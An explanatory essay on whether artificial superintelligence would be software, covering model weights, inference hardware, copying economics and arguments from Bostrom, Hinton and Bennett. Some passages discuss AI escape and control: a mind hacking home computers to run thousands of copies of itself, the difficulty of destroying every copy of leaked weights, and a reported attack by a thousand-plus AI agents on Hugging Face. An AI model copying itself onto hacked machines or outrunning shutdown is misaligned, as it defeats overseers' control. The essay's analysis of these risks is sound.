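# Would artificial superintelligence be software? What the assumption implies for speed, copying and control

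## What it means to call superintelligence software

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical artificial system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Forecasters often expect an ASI to think much faster than humans, run as a very large number of copies, spread between machines within hours, and therefore be hard to contain. These expectations depend on the assumption that an ASI would be a computer program that any suitable machine could run.

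Popular explainers include that assumption in their definitions of ASI. Mucci and Stryker (2023), writing for IBM, describe ASI as a "hypothetical software-based artificial intelligence (AI) system" with an intellectual scope beyond that of humans. TechTarget's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?* opens with almost the same phrase. Neither explainer gives a reason for the word "software-based", and both list technologies that fit it badly. Both count neuromorphic computing, hardware that imitates the brain's neurons and synapses, among the building blocks of ASI. TechTarget also lists brain implants intended to raise a person's intelligence, but a superintelligence produced that way would be mostly brain tissue.

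The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require it to be software. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he applied the term to "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. This definition is based on performance and does not specify a substrate, meaning the material or machinery that does the thinking. He had already written in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that his definition "leaves open how the superintelligence is implemented", and offered as candidates a digital computer, a set of networked computers, and cultured cortical tissue (brain cells grown in a laboratory). In his *FAQ* (1998), he added a human brain with extra circuitry. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person can, they are not intellects. As he pointed out,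 you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

Bostrom did expect computers to reach superintelligence first. Most of the 1998 paper estimates when they would match the brain's processing power and discusses how programmers might then find the right software. But this was a forecast, which could turn out wrong. The IBM wording makes being software part of the definition, so a vastly superhuman brain in a dish would not count as ASI.

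*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a US bill that they announced in September 2026, follows Bostrom in defining ASI by what it can do, and its definition does not use the word "software". The definition covers any AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers any AI system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bar is lower than Bostrom's, since matching humans is enough.

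### What a present-day model physically is

Today's AI systems are unusual software. Programmers write the code that runs them, but that code mostly multiplies and adds very long lists of numbers, and what the system has learned is stored in those numbers. In a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), the numbers start out random. Training feeds the model a huge amount of text and repeatedly adjusts each number slightly to make the model better at predicting what comes next. The resulting numbers are called the model's weights.

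A model's weights are stored as a file. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its technical description. At four bits each, a compact format for running models, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Moonshot published the file in July. Anyone may download it, modify it and run it on their own machines, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. Other companies keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet.

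A file does nothing until a computer runs it. Running a trained model is called inference, and for large models it happens on specialised chips in data centres. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into two phases. In "prefill", the chips process all the tokens of the user's text at once. In "decode", the model produces its answer one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. The weights do not change in either phase. Information specific to one conversation is stored in a separate working memory, the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text.

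Decode is the slow part because of the time it takes to move data, not to do arithmetic. *A3C3* (2026) describes how the weights have to travel from the memory to the processors for every token. A chip's memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move along that route. Kimi K3 reduces the load by using only part of itself for each token. It consists largely of 896 sub-networks ("experts") and picks 16 of them per token, so it uses about 104 billion weights instead of 2.8 trillion. At four bits each, that is still 52 gigabytes per token. By Ma and Patterson's figures for the newest generation of memory, the eight memory stacks on one Nvidia Rubin chip could together move up to about 16,000 gigabytes a second, enough to bring in those 52 gigabytes some 300 times a second. Spreading the model over more chips raises that ceiling, but the time the chips spend exchanging messages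 lowers the actual rate.

So memory bandwidth, not peak calculating speed, determines how many tokens per second a model can produce. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Memory capacity is also a constraint. Even with the largest memory stacks in Ma and Patterson's table, one Rubin chip would hold about half a terabyte, so the weights of Kimi K3 alone would need at least three such chips.

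Below, a copy means one running instance of a model, such as one conversation or one agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, using software tools). A duplicate of the stored file is a copy of the weights. A thousand copies do not need a thousand files, because the weights stay frozen and many instances can share a single set in memory, each with its own key-value cache. Operators run instances in batches, so that moving the weights to the processors once serves a step in many conversations. Adding a second copy therefore takes far less memory and processor time than running the first, until the caches fill the memory or the processors run out of time. Large groups of instances already exist. Over a thousand OpenAI agents were involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts the Kimi K3 file, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent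 AI* (2026).

### Three claims in one word

To call such a system "software-based" is to make three claims at once:

- It runs on digital computers.
- What it has learned can be stored as data and run exactly on other machines. This property will be called separability.
- It needs no particular body, meaning no specific set of limbs, sensors or organs on which its intelligence depends.

A chatbot satisfies all of these conditions, which is probably why people seldom consider them separately. Bostrom's cortical tissue is not digital, and no known method could copy what it had learned into a second dish. Other systems satisfy some of the conditions but not all.

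An AI model can be as easy to copy as any other file and still depend on a particular body. If a company trained a model to operate a two-armed warehouse robot, it could load the same weights into ten thousand robots of the same build overnight. But those weights would reflect how far that robot's gripper opens and what a shelf looks like from the height of its camera. The model might need a good deal of retraining to work on a robot with different arms, and in a data centre with no robots it would have nothing to control.

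A model can also be digital and bodiless without being software in the everyday sense. The startup Taalas, which the chipmaker AMD has since bought, makes a chip with one small language model wired permanently into its circuits. Replacing that model means manufacturing a new chip, which takes about two months according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). The company's own announcement, Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, contrasts such chips with "software-based implementations". Read literally, the IBM definition would exclude a superintelligence that ran on them. The model is still partly separable from the hardware, however, because its weights began as a file, and anyone who still has that file can copy it.

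Whole brain emulation, which TechTarget lists as one of the routes to ASI, means a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. Unlike the original brain, whose knowledge can't be copied out of it, the emulation would be digital, and its operators could duplicate it like any other file. It is unclear what would replace the body. A human brain develops while constantly exchanging signals with eyes, skin and muscles, and an emulation would presumably need a substitute for them. Bostrom thought in 1998 that any system built on the brain's principles would need rich sensory input, but he considered this easy to provide with cameras, microphones and touch sensors, plus robot limbs and a speaker if the system was also to act. If he was right, an emulation would need some source of bodily signals but not a particular body.

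### Which forecast rests on which claim

Copying an AI depends on its separability from the hardware it runs on. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that once one AI excels in some field, later ones might be able to take over its program or "synaptic weight-matrix" (now called weights) and immediately perform at the same level, without repeating the training. With open-weight models, this now takes only an ordinary download. To be useful, the copy still needs a machine big enough to run it and, for something like the warehouse model, the right pair of arms.

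Speed, by contrast, does not follow from being software, because the same weights run quickly on one machine and slowly on another. Bostrom's argument was about hardware from the start. If processors double in speed, an AI thinks twice as fast with no improvement in its program, and after a few doublings it becomes what he called a weak superintelligence, with roughly human abilities at a much higher pace. His clearest example would be an emulation, which at first would work exactly like the original brain and differ only in how fast the computer ran it. Electronic components are millions of times faster than neurons, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, puts this near the top of its list of advantages. But a model that has to wait for its weights to arrive from memory runs slower than its components. Taalas makes its small model less like software to speed it up,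 and claims that it runs nearly ten times faster than on the best rival hardware.

Control depends on both separability and hardware. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a federal agency whose tasks would include supervising "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If the ASI existed only as circuits on a few chips, with no file behind them, inspectors could count the chips and destroy them. If it were a file, they would have to find every copy of the weights, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that once strangers had been downloading the file for months, as they have with Kimi K3. But a file does no harm until it runs, and running a model of that size takes chips, memory and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide. The hardware would also determine how much time the inspectors had, because a system that thinks ten times faster gets ten times as much thinking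 done before anyone can shut it down.

Views on what ASI would be tend to fall into three groups. The first is that ASI would be fully software, digital and separable from any particular body or hardware, and so could run at great speed and in vast numbers of copies. The second is that intelligence cannot be separated from the body or hardware in which it develops, so an ASI might be impossible to copy. The third, between these two, is that ASI would be software, but its hardware would limit how fast it could think, how many copies could run and how quickly it could improve.

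## The view that superintelligence would be software

People who expect an ASI to be fully software mainly cite things a digital mind could do that a brain cannot. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists ten such advantages, five of which he attributes to hardware and five to software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.

### Bostrom's ten advantages

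Computer hardware has faster components than a brain. It also carries signals between them far faster, which allows a bigger mind. By Bostrom's calculation, an electronic system the size of a dwarf planet could still send a signal from any part to any other and back within about ten milliseconds. The skull and the body's energy supply limit how many neurons a person can have, whereas a computer's owner can keep adding processors and memory. Bostrom thought that extra memory might change the quality of thought. People can hold only four or five chunks of information in mind at once, and a machine that held far more might intuitively grasp relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. He also noted that transistors are more reliable than neurons and don't tire after a few hours of work, and that a machine could take in data from millions of sensors.

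Bostrom expected copies of one program to share a goal and to pass on what they learned by swapping files, and he counted both as advantages of software. A third advantage is that designers would add new mental modules. Humans have dedicated neural machinery for vision, so seeing feels easier than geometry homework even though it takes a massive amount of computation. An artificial mind could have comparable machinery for engineering or business strategy. The other two software advantages are editability and duplicability.

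A program is easier to experiment on than living tissue because it can be edited. Bostrom gives the example of a whole brain emulation, whose operators could add neurons to one area of the simulated cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and watch what happened. Doing this to a living brain would be far harder, and a surgeon could not restore a saved version if the experiment went wrong.

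Duplicability means that the owner of a program can quickly make "arbitrarily many high-fidelity copies", up to the limit of the available hardware. Humans reproduce slowly, and each newborn is helpless and has none of its parents' knowledge. A country that is short of ten thousand patent lawyers has to spend many years educating ten thousand people, but if it had one good digital patent lawyer, it would only need more computers to run the copies.

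The hardware and software halves of Bostrom's list support different conclusions. Any large electronic machine would have most of the hardware advantages, even a chip with its model wired in or a device whose knowledge nobody could copy. Duplicability, by contrast, is a reason to expect software in the strict sense, because both copying a system and sharing goals and memories among the copies require a program that can be separated from its hardware.

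### Sotala's survey and Danaher's reply

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, had already covered much of the same material. He sorted the advantages into four categories: better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. He also described how a digital mind could combine copying with editing. It could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modify each differently, test them over a long period, and delete those that the changes had harmed or failed to improve. This trial and error could produce improvements even if nobody understood why they worked.

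Sotala cited a benchmark problem in production planning as evidence that better algorithms can matter as much as better hardware. Computers solved it about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and improved algorithms for roughly 43,000. But this is a narrow, precisely defined mathematical problem, and the algorithms behind general intelligence may not have as much room for improvement.

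Some of his other estimates are now outdated. He calculated that if a mind hacked as many home computers as the largest criminal networks of the time had, it could make 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that each copy would need only about 10 trillion operations per second and that home computers would become a hundred times more powerful, but he did not account for memory. A model like Kimi K3 is far too big for a home computer's working memory, so a hacker would have to split each copy across many machines with slow connections between them.

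Sotala called it "an open question" how far digital minds could realise these advantages. More copies need more hardware, and most of the non-hardware advantages require minds that are easy to modify. If intelligence turned out to be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it might be slow and difficult. Extra processors might not add much speed either. Sotala cited Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from running parts of a program in parallel. If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however many processors share the rest.

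The philosopher John Danaher assessed the survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He found "a reasonably powerful case" that the advantages would give advanced AIs a decisive edge over humans, but judged them "not quite enough in themselves" to support the conclusions people usually draw. One such conclusion is that AIs would design better AIs in an accelerating cycle. This would require advantages in the skills needed to design AIs, so a machine with a perfect memory and a million copies would not start the cycle if it were bad at AI research.

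### Mortal and immortal computation

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton compared two ways to build a machine that learns. He argued for digital systems by examining the drawbacks of the alternative.

The first is the ordinary digital computer. Engineers designed it to follow instructions exactly, so every chip of a given type has to produce the same results from the same instructions. This takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but it lets the same model run on physically different machines. The model is immortal in the sense that if one machine burns out, the operator can load the weights onto another.

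But a computer that learns doesn't need anyone to tell it exactly what to do, so it may not need all this precision. The second way is to use analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying quantities such as voltages. To multiply a signal by a weight, an analog circuit can pass it through a component with the right electrical resistance, which takes very little power. No two analog components are quite alike, but a learning procedure could adjust the weights to suit one particular device, much as a child's brain learns with whatever neurons it has. The procedure would have to work without an accurate description of the device's quirks. Hinton knew of at least one such procedure and planned to present it at a Cambridge lecture announced in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023).

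The drawback is that weights tuned to one device are of little use on any other. When the device breaks, its knowledge is lost, so Hinton calls this mortal computation. The owner can pass the knowledge on only by training a new device to imitate the old one's outputs while the old one still works. (AI developers do something similar with digital models and call it distillation.) Hinton likened this kind of training to education, which he called "a slow and painful process".

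Hinton told Lazarus, in an interview for the *Spectator*, that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had thought brains were better than digital machines. According to an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a set of online notes, he changed his mind at Google while trying to design analog language models that would use much less power. He learned from this work what such models would have to give up. In a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said the idea that digital intelligence might simply be better had made him "really nervous" at the beginning of 2023.

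Hinton had two main reasons. Identical digital copies can study different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. This requires an exact account of the calculation that led to the error, which is hard to get from an analog device with unknown quirks. Hinton wrote that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation.

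This conclusion is about learning. Hinton considered biology more energy-efficient, since the brain runs about 100 trillion connections on roughly 30 watts. His argument from backpropagation could also fail if someone found an analog learning procedure that works equally well. The argument from copying would still hold, because weights specific to one device would not work on another.

Hinton sometimes overstates how exact the copying is. In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean critic points out that two machines running the same weights often give slightly different results because parallel chips handle rounding differently. The critic also notes that today's chatbots do not update their weights as they talk to users, so their copies are not constantly learning from one another. Both points are right, but neither affects separability much. A rounding difference might change a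 word in an answer, but the weights and the knowledge in them remain the same on both machines. Developers already combine the weight changes from many chips, though they do it during training.

### Train once, deploy many

Copying also gives developers an economic reason to choose software. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, observes that companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. The company pays for the training once, however many instances it runs.

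Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days, then runs it on groups of 30 chips, with each group holding one copy of the weights. Suppose also that a chip costs $50 a day, including electricity and buildings. These numbers are illustrative, but the daily rate is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of an AI chip at tens of thousands of dollars. With these numbers, training costs $150 million, and running one group for a year costs about $550,000.

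| Groups running for one year | Training cost per group | Running cost per group | Total per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 million | $0.55 million | $150.5 million |
| 100 | $1.5 million | $0.55 million | $2.05 million |
| 1,000 | $150,000 | $0.55 million | $0.70 million |
| 10,000 | $15,000 | $0.55 million | $0.56 million |

Training takes up nearly all the spending with one group, but is a minor expense with 10,000. The cost of a single copy is lower still, because many copies can share one set of weights. With 1,000 groups each serving 50 copies at a time, a copy would cost about $14,000 a year.

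Human workers offer no such saving. Sotala cited a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to the age of 18, and each new child costs about as much as the last. Mortal computers would have a similar problem. A company that wanted a thousand of them would have to pay to teach each one, even if the first could tutor the rest. To compete, mortal computers would have to be far cheaper to run.

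Erdil and Besiroglu go further and argue that AI has increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the computing power yields more than twice the output. Let *T* be the computing power spent on training a model and *I* the computing power spent on running it. They make two assumptions:

- For a given model, doubling *I* doubles the output, since twice as many copies do twice as much work.
- Developers can trade training for running. If they divide *T* by some number *x*, they can keep the output the same by multiplying *I* by *x^c*, where *c* is a constant that describes how good the trade is.

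Setting *x* equal to *T* shrinks training to a single unit and raises running power to *I* × *T^c*, with no change in output. By the first assumption, output is proportional to running power when training is fixed, so output is proportional to *I* × *T^c*. Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If it is exactly 1, a company that doubles both *T* and *I* gets four times the output, because it has twice as many copies and each is twice as productive.

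They acknowledge that this can't go on forever. The trade between training and running usually works only over a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and their calculation leaves out the fall in prices that a large increase in AI output might cause. But within those limits, a company with more chips gains twice from software, which helps explain why companies are willing to spend so much on a single training run.

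### Whether software is enough

The record so far favors software. The leading general-purpose AI systems are all digital models, and no analog system can do nearly as wide a range of tasks. But companies have spent enormous sums on digital models and very little on analog ones, partly for the economic reasons above, so the comparison is not a fair test of what each approach could eventually achieve.

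The argument also leaves open whether software can reach general intelligence. The advantages Bostrom and Hinton describe show only that digital systems would be better placed than brains if they reached it. Danaher noted this condition when he wrote that computers have an edge "if they can acquire all the competencies" that general intelligence requires. Calculators have had most of Bostrom's hardware advantages for decades and can be copied perfectly, but they don't have general intelligence.

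Today's models have acquired many of those competencies, though not yet all. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tried out six models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and the models are improving quickly, so this is poor evidence of any permanent limit. It does mean that the human brain, which isn't software, is still the only complete example of general intelligence.

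### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation can be used to argue that superintelligence would be software. It would produce a program, although people often treat it as a rival to AI because it starts from a brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide, lists it among the five routes to superintelligence that Bostrom considered, along with artificial intelligence, improved biological brains, links between brains and computers, and networks or organisations.

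Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a "software model" of it. The builders would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules for how each part changes over time, but they would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, called the result "software-based intelligence", and IBM's definition of ASI also uses the term "software-based". An emulation would have most of the software advantages on Bostrom's list, although he doubted that early emulations could swap memories, since each brain would store them in its own format.

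Emulation also helps fill the gap in the argument by giving a reason to think that some program could be generally intelligent. The reason comes from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If what the brain does is a computation in this sense, a program could do it too. Sandberg and Bostrom added that this would not make the program feasible, because it might need more computing power than anyone could ever build.

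In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers acknowledged another way for the argument to fail. If no program could reproduce a neuron's response to its inputs, a complete digital duplicate of the brain would be impossible. Chalmers assumed that a program could, and devoted most of the paper to whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Those questions matter less here than they would to someone considering uploading, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by its performance.

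Brains are probably chaotic, so a tiny error in the scan would eventually make the emulation diverge from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom did not think this ruled out emulation, because a living brain works despite being full of random noise, and an emulation would only have to behave as the original might have.

Emulating a human brain is a long way off. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce some specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known patterns of activity in its circuits. Nobody knows how much computing power a human emulation would need. Sotala reported Sandberg and Bostrom's most likely range as 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second, a ten-million-fold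 difference.

Sandberg (2014) himself called the project "far outside current capabilities" and possibly not feasible even in theory.

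## The view that intelligence cannot be separated from its body or hardware

Whole brain emulation assumes that a brain's intelligence would survive the move to a computer, which some researchers doubt. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that the idea of an intelligent program is confused. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that a mind needs a body that acts in the world. Others are working on machines, some made of living cells, whose knowledge may be impossible to copy. An ASI that depended on its body or hardware might exist in only one place, and forecasts that rely on millions of copies would be wrong.

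### Bennett's computational dualism

Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, observes that a program acts only through the hardware that interprets it. He concludes that nobody can say how intelligent a program is without saying what it runs on. He builds his case on a result about AIXI, a hypothetical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical ideal of intelligence.

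AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing the world it observes. It discards any program that contradicts its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the remaining programs. For example, after seeing the digits 0101010101, AIXI expects the next digit to be 0, because "repeat 01" is shorter than a program that prints those ten digits and then only ones. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, but theorists at first took it to be an upper limit on intelligence.

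The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One language might have a one-symbol command for "repeat 01" where another needs a page of code. Theorists therefore choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure length in its language. Bennett accepts that this choice hardly matters if a system only makes predictions. A fixed translator program can convert one machine's language into another's, so changing the machine changes the limit on wrong predictions only by a constant.

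The choice of reference machine matters much more for an agent that acts, because its actions affect what it observes. Suppose the reference machine has a very short program for a world in which opening a certain door ends all reward forever. An AIXI that uses this machine will start out almost certain that opening the door is disastrous, so it will never open it and never find out that it was wrong. An AIXI with a different reference machine might open the door and collect whatever is on the other side.

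Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of reference machine "undermines all existing optimality properties for AIXI". AIXI gets the highest possible score on Shane Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence, but only if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. Bennett's *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) quotes their finding and also cites Leike's conclusion that any claim about AIXI's performance is "entirely subjective".

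Bennett thinks this problem affects all software, and explains why with an informal formula, f3(f2(f1)). Here f1 is the software, f2 is the interpreter that runs it, and f3 is the world in which it pursues its goals, including any body it has. So f2(f1) is what the machine does when it runs the program, and f3(f2(f1)) is what happens as a result. For example, a program might output the number 1 to make a robot cross a room. If one robot's wiring turns 1 into "roll forward" and another's turns it into "roll backward", the program will succeed with the first robot and fail with the second. The program's success depends on f2(f1), so Bennett concludes that no claim about the performance of f1 alone can be objective.

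Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who believed that mind and body were separate substances. He thinks AI researchers have recast software as the mind and hardware as the body. He argues that software is "nothing more than the configuration of hardware", and that Hinton's "immortal" computations, which could supposedly outlast any particular machine, therefore "do not exist and never have".

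### Bennett's limit on intelligence

Bennett's alternative draws on enactivism, which treats mind, body and environment as inseparable. On this view, someone who solves a maths problem with pen and paper is partly thinking with the pen and paper. Bennett therefore describes a mind by its behaviour rather than as a program.

He defines a fact as the set of possible states of the world in which it is true. A computer or body can express only a limited set of facts, which he calls its vocabulary. A task consists of some inputs and the correct outputs for them. To learn a task, a system must find a rule that fits the examples it has seen and also works on new ones.

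Usually many rules fit the examples. AIXI would favour the shortest, whereas Bennett favours the "weakest", the one compatible with the largest number of statements in the vocabulary. A child who has been told to hush in two libraries might conclude "be quiet in these two buildings" or "be quiet where people are reading". The second rule is less specific and will probably serve the child better in a third library. In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett reports that weak rules generalised 110 to 500 percent more often than short ones in experiments. His doctoral thesis, Bennett (2025), *How to Build Conscious Machines*, words this as 110 to 500 percent *of* the rate for short rules, which at the lower end would be an improvement of only a tenth.

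He also proves that a rule's length is meaningless unless the vocabulary is limited. In a language with a separate word for every possible fact, any rule could be stated in a single word.

Bennett derives an upper bound on intelligence from this framework. The ideal system would always choose the weakest rule that worked, and its vocabulary would leave as much room as possible for weak rules. That room is greatest when the vocabulary contains every fact there is. No finite machine could have such a vocabulary, and even a very large vocabulary might make tasks too hard to compute. He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed.

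That conclusion goes well beyond the proof. Brains are finite too, so the same bound applies to them, and the paper doesn't show how close humans are to it. A machine could fall far short of the ideal and still greatly outperform people in almost every domain, which is all that ASI requires. The proof also doesn't address what goals such a machine would have, so it gives little reason to expect safety beyond the hope that a weaker system would do less damage.

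### Does dependence on hardware prevent copying?

Bennett is right that what software does depends on the hardware running it, but this doesn't prevent exact copying. If a company runs a program on one machine and then loads it onto a second machine of the same design, the second machine will run it in the same way. In the same surroundings, the resulting behavior will also be the same. The company needs a suitable machine as well as the file, but it can buy one.

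Bennett's own account of software supports this. He writes that if the hardware of two computers matches "down to the value of each and every bit", their software must match too. Copying a program means setting the relevant bits of one machine to match those of another. This does not require programs to exist in a realm of pure mathematics, which Bennett thinks immortal computation would need. The second machine can have a different design as long as it can imitate f2, which is how people play old console games on laptops.

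His argument is more useful as a warning about claims such as "this model is superintelligent", which leave out the hardware and the surroundings. A model that trades shares profitably on a fast computer might lose money on one a hundred times slower, even if it made the same decisions, because prices would have moved by then.

Bennett's thesis gives a stronger reason to doubt that a superintelligence could be copied. He describes the world as a stack of layers in which hardware interprets software and physics interprets hardware, and claims that living things are more adaptable than AI because they "delegate adaptation further down" the stack. Cells and organs adjust without direction from the brain, whereas a computer chip's circuits stay fixed after manufacture while the data changes. If superintelligence required hardware that kept reorganising itself, f2 would soon differ from machine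 to machine, and a program that worked on one might fail on the next. Whether superintelligence requires such hardware is an empirical question, and the success of digital models so far is some evidence that it doesn't.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Supporters of embodied cognition claim, more specifically than Bennett, that general intelligence develops only in a body that senses the world and acts on it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, became known in the 1980s for insect-like robots that walked and avoided obstacles without a detailed internal map. Bennett quotes his line that "the best model of the world is the world itself". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks argued that an AI's concepts had to be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He also pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could see and move around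 well, but comparatively little time to get from there to language and mathematics. He inferred that perception and movement were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine had them.

*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among four common fallacies about AI. Mitchell drew on research suggesting that human thought is bound up with perception, action and emotion. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubted it would survive more than a few days. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for a particular body and way of life, so it makes little sense to imagine a brain in a jar getting ever smarter.

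The Berlin roboticist Oliver Brock accepts that the body matters, but considers "embodied intelligence" a muddled term. In *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), he points out that every intelligence runs on something physical, whether neurons or etched circuits, so in practice "nothing can be disembodied". He also rejects a sharp division between brain and body, because the brain is part of the body and the retina processes an image before passing it on.

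Brock focuses on how a system computes rather than where. He writes that digital, analog and other kinds of computation have the same power in principle, but a problem that is hard for one may be easy for another. Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" for cases in which a body's shape and material perform part of the computation. A robot with stiff metal fingers needs careful calculation to pick up a strawberry without crushing it. One with soft rubber fingers can just close its hand, because the rubber bends to fit the fruit.

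The file of the robot's weights would not include its soft fingers, so a stiff-fingered robot loaded with that file would lack part of the skill. But the company could make more rubber fingers, so this kind of dependence on a body makes copying slower and more expensive without preventing it.

Much also depends on whether an intelligence needs a body only to learn or also to think. If it needs one only to learn, developers could train a single robot for years and then run copies of its weights in a data centre. People who become almost completely paralysed offer some support for this possibility, since they often reason as well as before, and some have written books. But they still have their senses and the memory of a working body, so they don't show that a mind could do without a body from the start.

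Language models are a better test of that, because they have never had bodies. Computers became fluent in language and good at mathematics before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, which is the reverse of the order that Brooks's evolutionary argument would suggest. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The attack on Hugging Face a year later showed that large numbers of AI agents could also act on the world, or at least on its computer networks.

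These models may well get their understanding from the people who wrote their training text, all of whom had bodies, as a defender of embodied cognition could argue. But the models seem able to do a lot with that secondhand experience, and once a model has learned from it, anyone with the weights can copy the result. The defender could also point out that no model is yet generally intelligent. Models still fall short of what employers such as Epoch AI expect of staff, but this could have many causes, such as poor memory over long projects, and nobody has shown that the lack of a body is the main one.

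Robots provide better evidence for the embodied view. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play board games like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is still broadly true of work with the hands. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks criticised companies that hoped to train humanoid robots mainly on videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense.

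If Brooks is right, developers need to collect a different kind of data, but a robot trained on that data could still store what it learned as a file. Driverless taxis already work like this. In spring 2025 the American company Waymo provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week with about 1,500 cars. Driving in traffic is a highly embodied skill, but Waymo can install its driving software on each new car that has the right sensors, instead of teaching each one to drive.

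### Analog chips, living neurons and enhanced brains

Even if software can be intelligent, the first ASI might not be software. Hinton's mortal computation, in which each device's knowledge dies with it, is the best-known description of such a machine. Alexander Ororbia and the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the idea further in *Mortal Computation* (2023). A living thing has to keep itself in existence, for example by finding energy and repairing damage, and they treat its intelligence as part of that effort. They suggest that engineers could build machines on the same principle. Such a machine would be mortal in a stronger sense than Hinton's analog computers, because it would have to keep itself going to think at all. So far this work is mostly theoretical.

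Existing brain-like hardware is much smaller than a brain, and what it learns can often be copied. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer announced in 2024, has about 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 75 times as many, and each is far more complicated than Intel's version. Hala Point's chips are digital, so its operators can save what it has learned and load it onto another machine of the same type. As with any other digital computer, what it has learned can therefore outlast the original hardware.

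Analog chips come closer to what Hinton had in mind. Ambrogio and colleagues (2023), an IBM-led team, described a chip with 35 million memory devices that represent weights by how well they conduct electricity. Five of these chips ran a speech-recognition model with about 45 million weights. Kimi K3 has about 60,000 times as many. The team had trained the model on ordinary computers before writing the weights onto the chips, so if a chip broke, they could program another from the same file. An analog computer would be mortal only if it learned on its own hardware and adjusted to that hardware's quirks.

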